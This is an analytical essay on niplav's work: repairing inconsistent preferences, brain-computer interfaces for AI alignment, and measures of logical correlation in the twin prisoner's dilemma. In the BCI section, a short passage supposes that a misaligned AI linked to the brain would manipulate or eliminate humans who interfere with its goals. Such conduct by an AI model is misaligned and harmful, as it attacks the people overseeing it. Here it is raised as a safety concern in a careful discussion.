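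The conjecture is false. Suppose someone prefers each of five excellent restaurants to each of three good ones, each good one to a poor one, and all nine to a terrible one, and makes no other comparisons. If every preference has strength 1, the best-fitting scores are 0.45 for the excellent restaurants, −0.4 for the good ones, −1.05 for the poor one and −1 for the terrible one. HodgeRank puts the terrible restaurant above the poor one, even though the person prefers the poor one.

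This happens because the terrible restaurant loses to the excellent ones by only 1, which keeps its score up. The person never compared the poor restaurant with the excellent ones, so its score falls further. These preferences have gaps but no circles, and in such cases the edit method never removes an arrow. Realistic preference strengths would help HodgeRank here, because most people prefer an excellent restaurant to a terrible one more strongly than to a good one.

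### Why a short list of rankings can't keep everything

niplav proved that no method can keep every locally consistent part in at least one of its answers and also guarantee a manageable number of answers. The proof uses *n* circles of three options each. The person prefers everything in a higher circle to everything in a lower one.

1. Each locally consistent part contains exactly two options from every circle. All three would form a circle, and if there were fewer than two, another would fit.
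2. There are three ways to choose two options from a circle, so there are 3^*n* such parts.
3. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three arrows in a circle, so it keeps at most 2^*n* parts.
4. Keeping all of them therefore takes at least 3^*n* / 2^*n* = 1.5^*n* rankings.

With ten circles, or 30 options, there are 59,049 parts and each ranking keeps at most 1,024, so at least 58 rankings are needed. With 100 circles, the minimum is about 4 × 10¹⁷ rankings. No method could list that many in a reasonable time, though niplav notes that a more compact description might exist in this case.

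It isn't clear that anyone should want to keep all these parts. In a circle of three, every arrow is a locally consistent part, but any ranking breaks at least one. For ten circles, the edit method returns 59,049 rankings, and each part is kept in at least one of them. HodgeRank returns one ranking with ten three-way ties, which is far easier to use.

### Why lotteries are harder

The other two axioms concern lotteries. People violate one of them, independence, in the Allais paradox, an experiment with two choices, one between A₁ and B₁ and the other between A₂ and B₂.

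| Lottery | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₁ | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B₁ | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| A₂ | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| B₂ | 90% | 0% | 10% |

People tend to choose A₁, the certain million, over B₁, but B₂ over A₂. A₁ and B₁ share an 89% chance of $1 million, and A₂ and B₂ share an 89% chance of nothing. Apart from these shared chances, the two choices are identical. If the utility of nothing is 0, choosing A₁ means 0.11 U($1m) is greater than 0.10 U($5m), and choosing B₂ means the opposite.

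Arrows between outcomes can't represent this, even if each arrow has a strength. niplav gives a simpler example in which every lottery yields either *α* or *β*. Someone prefers a 75% chance of *α* to a 25% chance, but prefers a 30% chance of *α* to a 70% chance. Representing this would take arrows in both directions between *α* and *β*, which would not show which lotteries the person prefers. niplav also considered recording a preference for every pair of lotteries. This leaves nothing out, but even two outcomes allow infinitely many lotteries, and niplav found no way to make preferences in this form consistent. niplav considers neither representation satisfactory.

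We can avoid the storage problem because a real person makes only finitely many choices. Each choice gives an inequality like the two above, and we could look for utilities that violate as few of them as possible. For the Allais choices, we could give up either one, so the result is again a tie. Someone who values certainty for its own sake may not want to give up either, and could reasonably reject the independence axiom instead. niplav has since written that they would lower their confidence in the axioms.

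### When the picture of the world changes

In 2011, Peter de Blanc, who introduced the term "ontological crisis", proposed a way for an agent to carry its values over to a new model of the world. Each model consists of states and the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another. The agent searches for a translation between old and new states that makes the two models' transition probabilities match as closely as possible. It then values each new state according to the old states that correspond to it. De Blanc acknowledged that the search for a translation is infeasible for large models.

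niplav's alternative is faster but needs to know the correspondence in advance. For each old option, someone has to specify how far it turned out to be each of the new ones, using numbers that add up to at most 1. A total of 0 means that the old option doesn't exist. If the agent preferred *x* to *y* with strength *w*, and *x* is now partly *x*′ and *y* partly *y*′, the preference for *x*′ over *y*′ increases by

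(share of *x* that is *x*′) × (share of *y* that is *y*′) × *w*.

After adding up these contributions, the agent repairs the result with HodgeRank or another method.

An example from niplav's draft shows a weakness of HodgeRank. An agent prefers fruit to nothing, then learns that "fruit" is apples (0.8) and tomatoes (0.2). If the old preference had a strength of 1, the agent now prefers an apple to nothing by 0.8 and a tomato to nothing by 0.2. To match both strengths, HodgeRank places apples 0.6 above tomatoes. But the agent never preferred apples to tomatoes, and the gap exists only because apples are more typical fruit. The edit method would leave their order open.

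The result can also depend on when the agent repairs its preferences. In a simplified version of niplav's example, an agent prefers *d* to *c* by 0.16 and *d* to *e* by 0.12, and can't compare *c* with *e*. If it repairs its preferences now, HodgeRank puts *e* ahead of *c* by 0.04, and the agent keeps this preference if *d* later turns out not to exist. If it learns that *d* doesn't exist before the repair, it loses both original preferences and ends up indifferent between *c* and *e*.

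niplav conjectured that some other method would make the timing irrelevant. No method can do this if it also leaves consistent preferences alone. Suppose *e* is the option that turns out not to exist. The remaining preference, *d* over *c* by 0.16, is already consistent, so a late repair keeps it, and an early repair must give the same 0.16. By the same reasoning, an early repair must put *d* ahead of *e* by 0.12, and therefore *e* ahead of *c* by 0.04.

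Now suppose *d* is the option that doesn't exist. Removing it leaves no arrows, but a late repair would still have to put *e* ahead of *c* by 0.04 to match an early one. If the two original strengths were swapped, it would have to put *c* ahead, again with no arrows. It can't do both from the same starting point, so an agent that keeps revising its picture of the world may end up with different preferences depending on when it repairs them.

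## Two shorter essays: brain-computer interfaces and logical correlation

The preference project takes a person's preferences as known. A device that reads signals from the brain might help discover them, which is one of the uses niplav considers in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment* (2021). AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. Elon Musk had said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, existed to help with alignment, but niplav couldn't find a satisfactory explanation of how, so they tried to collect the arguments themselves. They warned readers that they were neither a neuroscientist nor an alignment researcher and knew very little about brain-computer interfaces (BCIs).

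### How BCIs might help

Brain-computer interfaces might help people think better. niplav imagines holding about 11 items in working memory instead of about seven, or sending a colleague a complicated mental model without having to explain it. With large enough gains, people might avert a catastrophe themselves or not need superintelligent AI.

BCIs would also give neuroscientists better access to living brains, which could speed up whole-brain emulation (running a copy of someone's brain as software). Emulated researchers would share most human values, and if they ran faster than biological ones, they could do years of alignment research in months. This would help only if they arrived before dangerous AI and worked more on alignment than on making AI more capable.

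Other proposals connect people to the AI directly. Someone wearing a BCI could rate the outcomes an AI proposes, or follow its reasoning in real time and spot undesirable plans. Developers could also leave long-term planning to people with BCIs and have the AI plan only for the short term.

### The trouble with merging

Musk hopes that humans will merge with AI. The fullest account of this idea niplav found was a 2017 article by the blogger Tim Urban, in which the AI would feel like part of the self, much as the limbic system (a set of brain areas involved in emotion and appetite) does. niplav replies that, unlike the limbic system, a misaligned AI would be a more intelligent optimizer than the rest of the brain, with goals of its own.

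Such an AI would have a reason to get rid of any human who could interfere with its plans, and a device that writes to the brain would give it a way to manipulate that human. A read-only device would be safer. If the AI is already aligned, though, there is little need to merge with it. A commenter on niplav's essay quoted the researcher Carl Shulman making the same point, that the plan "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with". (AGI is AI with general, roughly human-level abilities.)

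niplav also raises the opportunity cost. Money and talent spent on BCIs could go to interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, which niplav considers useful in many scenarios.

Finally, BCIs would help the people making AI more capable as much as the people making it safe. niplav concludes that widespread BCIs would bring no net benefit in expectation unless they made people wiser as well as more intelligent. This conclusion needs more support, because capabilities research also depends on chips and computing time, which cleverer researchers can't speed up as easily as their own thinking. If alignment research depends less on them, enhancing everyone equally would favour alignment, but niplav gives no evidence on whether it does.

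### Is faster supervision enough?

niplav is most persuaded by the argument that BCIs only speed up what people can already do. Someone at a keyboard can give an AI feedback or inspect its workings, just more slowly. If a BCI makes people twice as good at supervising an AI, the advantage is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable.

If AI capability doubles every year, a twofold gain in supervision offsets one year of growth, and a tenfold gain offsets about 3.3 years, since 2^3.3 is roughly 10. According to a survey quoted in the comments, the futurist Ray Kurzweil similarly argued in 2001 that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace with AI for only a couple more decades.

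This limits the value of BCIs but doesn't make it zero. An extra year could matter a great deal if researchers used it to find an alignment method that keeps working as AI improves. The calculation also assumes that the need for supervision grows in proportion to capability, an assumption niplav doesn't defend.

Robert Long (2021), in *Using Brain-Computer Interfaces to get more data for AI alignment*, agreed that nobody had explained merging and considered other uses. Developers could train a model to imitate people's brain signals along with their words, which might make it think more like people. Brain signals could also convey a person's reaction to an AI's answer in more detail than a yes or no. These uses need only devices that read brain signals, perhaps from outside the skull.

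If brain data only supply the same information as behaviour, but faster, niplav's argument still applies. But brain data might also supply information that behaviour can't. For example, the gambler from the preference project may enjoy the casino or go there out of compulsion, and an AI that initially considers the two equally likely can't learn which is true from the visits alone.

Suppose a brain signal appears on 80% of visits if the gambler enjoys them and on 40% if they don't. One appearance makes enjoyment twice as likely as compulsion, and five independent appearances make it 32 times as likely. This gain remains when the AI becomes twice as capable, so the doubling argument fails here.

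However, Long recognizes that researchers would first need to match signals to actual feelings, which might be difficult. If they do this by asking people how they feel, they are relying on behaviour again, and any self-deception in the answers carries over into how they interpret the signals.

After collecting the arguments, niplav remained sceptical but valued research on BCIs for alignment about 1.5 times as highly as before. They gave this number only "if pressed", and without a starting value it can't be used to work out how much anyone should spend.

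In a 2023 reply to the EA Forum question *Brain-computer interfaces and brain organoids in AI alignment?*, niplav repeated that merging was poorly defined and that unaligned AI shouldn't have access to anyone's neural state. They also rejected the premise that alignment is hard because AI would struggle to understand human values. In their view, the problem is "making cognition aimable at all". This is a better objection to Long's proposal than the doubling argument, because an AI could know exactly what people want and still pursue something else.

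niplav again asked for an actual explanation of how BCIs would help. A two-hour workshop had tried to list the possibilities that January. According to *Distillation of Neurotech and Alignment Workshop January 2023*, participants ranked their ideas by impact, feasibility, timeline and cost, which is a start but not yet a worked-out path.

### Raising human intelligence

niplav is also interested in making people more intelligent by other means. In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker that supports work on AI safety and other risks to humanity's future, advertised its openness to "weirder" projects in *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*. niplav asked how high the bar was for projects to increase human intelligence, or to create very intelligent animals that could work with humans. They had found no obviously relevant grants in the fund's database and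 wondered whether they should try to fill the gap.

niplav also planned to give $2,410 to the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* calls this the most feasible way to amplify human intelligence, and therefore among the top few priorities for reducing the risk from AI.

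A child conceived today won't be doing research for about 20 years, so the plan helps only if dangerous AI takes that long to arrive or people delay it. The plan is also open to niplav's own objection to BCIs, since some of those children may grow up to make AI more capable.

### The twin prisoner's dilemma

niplav's essay *Logical Correlation* is about a different relation between minds: how similarly two programs arrive at their outputs. The motivation is a puzzle called the twin prisoner's dilemma. In the version that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz uses in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police arrest Twinky and her clone, and each must decide alone whether to confess. Neither cares what happens to the other. Twinky's sentence, in years, depends on both choices:

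| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 | 10 |
| Twinky confesses | 0 | 5 |

Whatever the clone does, Twinky gets a shorter sentence by confessing. But if the two run exactly the same algorithm on the same inputs, they will make the same choice. Each will then serve one year if they stay silent or five if they confess, which is a strong reason to stay silent. niplav would cooperate with their twin for this reason, even if the twin had a slightly longer fingernail.

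Silence can be Twinky's better choice even if the clone differs somewhat from her. Suppose she thinks the clone will match her choice with probability *r*, whichever choice she makes. She expects 10 − 9*r* years if she stays silent and 5*r* years if she confesses, so silence is better when *r* is above 5/7, or about 71%.

Schwarz thinks Twinky should confess anyway, because her choice doesn't affect her clone. To get agents that cooperate, he would make them care about each other rather than change their decision theory.

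Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, recommends silence. Under this theory, an agent considers what would happen if the theory itself recommended each option. Which option it recommends is a mathematical fact, so to evaluate any other option, the agent has to suppose that a mathematical falsehood is true. Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the consequences of such a supposition. *Operationalizing FDT* is one attempt to define that calculation.

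niplav works on a neighbouring gap, which is what to do about agents that are similar but not identical. They quote Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who suggested that an agent's control over others "should drop off sharply as logical correlation decreases" and asked how this works.

The gap matters outside thought experiments about clones. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* begins with an election that Kang is losing to Kodos by 50,220 votes to 50,833. One more vote for Kang changes nothing. But if 613 other Kang supporters use the same reasoning as you to decide whether to vote, the result depends on what you all decide. None of them is your exact copy, so you need some way to tell whose reasoning is similar enough to yours.

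### A simple measure

niplav defines the measure for Turing machines, idealized computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. A program *p* consists of its code and the list of tape states *t* after each step. If it halts after *l* steps, the last state, *t*[*l*], is its output *o*. The measure, which niplav writes with the Chinese character 合 ("joining"), is

合(*p*₁, *p*₂, γ) = *d*(*o*₁, *o*₂) + 1 − exp(−Σ γ^*k* · *d*(*t*₁[*l*₁ − *k*], *t*₂[*l*₂ − *k*])),

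where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to the smaller of *l*₁ and *l*₂. Here *d* is any distance between two strings of 0s and 1s, such as the number of places where they differ, and γ gives less weight to steps further from the end. A lower result means a higher logical correlation.

For example, take two programs that start at the left of a two-cell tape containing 00. Program P writes a 1, moves right and writes another 1. Program Q moves right without changing anything, writes a 1, moves back and writes another. Counting back from the end, and treating the starting tape as *t*[0], their tapes are:

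| Steps before the end | P | Q | Cells that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 01 | 2 |
| 2 | 00 | 00 | 0 |

With γ = 0.5, the sum is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 = 1, so 合 = 0 + 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. Programs with the same output always score between 0 and 1, so at 0.63 P and Q count as fairly different, although they do the same thing in a different order.

Q also takes one more step than P, which the formula ignores. niplav suggests an optional penalty for this, but it conflicts with their aim of giving similar outputs more weight than similar steps. A difference of two steps adds 4, enough to rank a program with the same output as P behind one that takes as many steps as P but gets a single cell wrong.

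The formula also has a mathematical flaw. niplav calls it a pseudometric, which requires that going from one program to another through a third is never shorter than going directly. Three programs that all leave the tape at 00 violate this requirement. The first halts after one step without changing anything, the second does nothing for three steps, and the third writes a 1, erases it, and halts on its third step. The first is at distance 0 from both of the others, because the formula compares only as many steps as the shorter program has. With γ = 0.5, the second and third are 0.22 apart, but the route between them through the first has length 0.

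niplav was less sure about how to treat opposites. Suppose a program does everything Twinky does and then reverses the answer. It is as tightly linked to her as an exact copy, but the formula puts it further away than an unrelated program that happens to give her answer. niplav accepted this for the time being. A commenter asked why the measure should be a distance at all, when ordinary correlations can be negative. A negative value would suit the reversed twin, against whom Twinky should confess and go free.

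### A refined measure

niplav wanted to distinguish a true twin from a program that gives the same output for different reasons. The simple formula can't always do this. Take a tape containing 10 and two programs that start on the right-hand cell. Both move left, move right again, and write a 1. Program C writes a 1 because it is copying the left-hand cell, while program W would write a 1 whatever it found there. Their tapes match at every step, so 合 = 0. If the left-hand cell had contained a 0, however, their outputs would have differed.

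niplav's refined measure looks at which cells influence the result. It uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a group's achievement among its members. For a set *N* of *n* players, where *v*(*S*) is what a group *S* achieves, player *j* gets

φ*ⱼ* = Σ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! × (*v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*)),

summed over all groups *S* without *j*. This is the average difference that *j* makes by joining. The players here are the cells on the tape. A cell "joins" by flipping its value partway through the run, and *v* is the value of one chosen cell in the final output.

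The list of all cells' Shapley values at step *k* is the program's profile, F(*p*, *k*). If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the values of the chosen cell in the two outputs, the refined measure is

挧(*p*₁, *p*₂, *b*₁, *b*₂) = [*b*₁ ≠ *b*₂] + 1 − max exp(−Σ *d*(σ(F(*p*₁, *k*)), F(*p*₂, *k*))).

The bracket is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they match, and *k* runs from 1 to the length of the shorter program. The maximum is over all rearrangements σ of the cells, with the same σ used at every step. This lets a program match its mirror image, which the simple formula treats as very different. For *d*, niplav provisionally uses the mean squared difference.

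For C and W, the output is the right-hand cell. After one step, flipping the left-hand cell would change C's output from 1 to 0, so C's profile is (−1, 0). No flip would change W's output, so its profile is (0, 0). The mean squared difference between the profiles is 0.5. At the other two steps the profiles match, so 挧 = 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39, and the refined measure distinguishes the two programs.

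niplav is still unhappy with it. Allowing every rearrangement makes some dissimilar programs look alike, and programs like P and Q, which do the same work in a different order, still look too different. Flipping a cell can also keep a program from halting. A program that moves right until it finds a 1 will run forever if the only 1 becomes a 0, and then *v* has no value. The cost is high as well, because exact Shapley values for 20 cells require over a million runs at each step.

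Even with a perfect version, Twinky wouldn't know what to do, because she needs to know whether the chance of a matching choice is above 71%, and neither formula gives a probability. niplav warns at the top of the essay that it is a "premature formalization".

### Other ways to compare programs

niplav considered running both programs on many different starting tapes and measuring their mutual information, which is how much the history of one tape reveals about the other. They wouldn't be surprised if this turned out to be the right definition, but it needs many runs, and they wanted to compare programs as fixed objects without varying the input. For Twinky, varying the input is an advantage. The same runs would show how often the two programs make the same choice, which is close to the probability she needs.

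A commenter suggested asking how long a program would have to be, or how long it would have to run, to produce one program's output with the help of the other. One could ask the same about all the intermediate steps. The commenter thought these quantities were "bad at being metrics", partly because getting from one program to another can be harder than getting back. *Information Distance* (Bennett, Gács and colleagues, 1998) had already defined a distance between any two objects based on the shortest programs that convert one into the other. That distance would put a long output close to the same output with every cell flipped, since a short program can do the flipping. But nobody can compute shortest program lengths in general. Outputs like "confess" and "stay silent" are also so short that any two decisions would look close, so the comparison would have to use the programs' steps.

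Another commenter on *Logical Correlation* doubted that similarity was the right thing to measure. They argued that programs rarely control each other but can coordinate by agreeing to follow a third program that serves as a kind of contract. Twinky and a stranger with a completely different mind could then both stay silent if each could verify that the other would follow the same contract.
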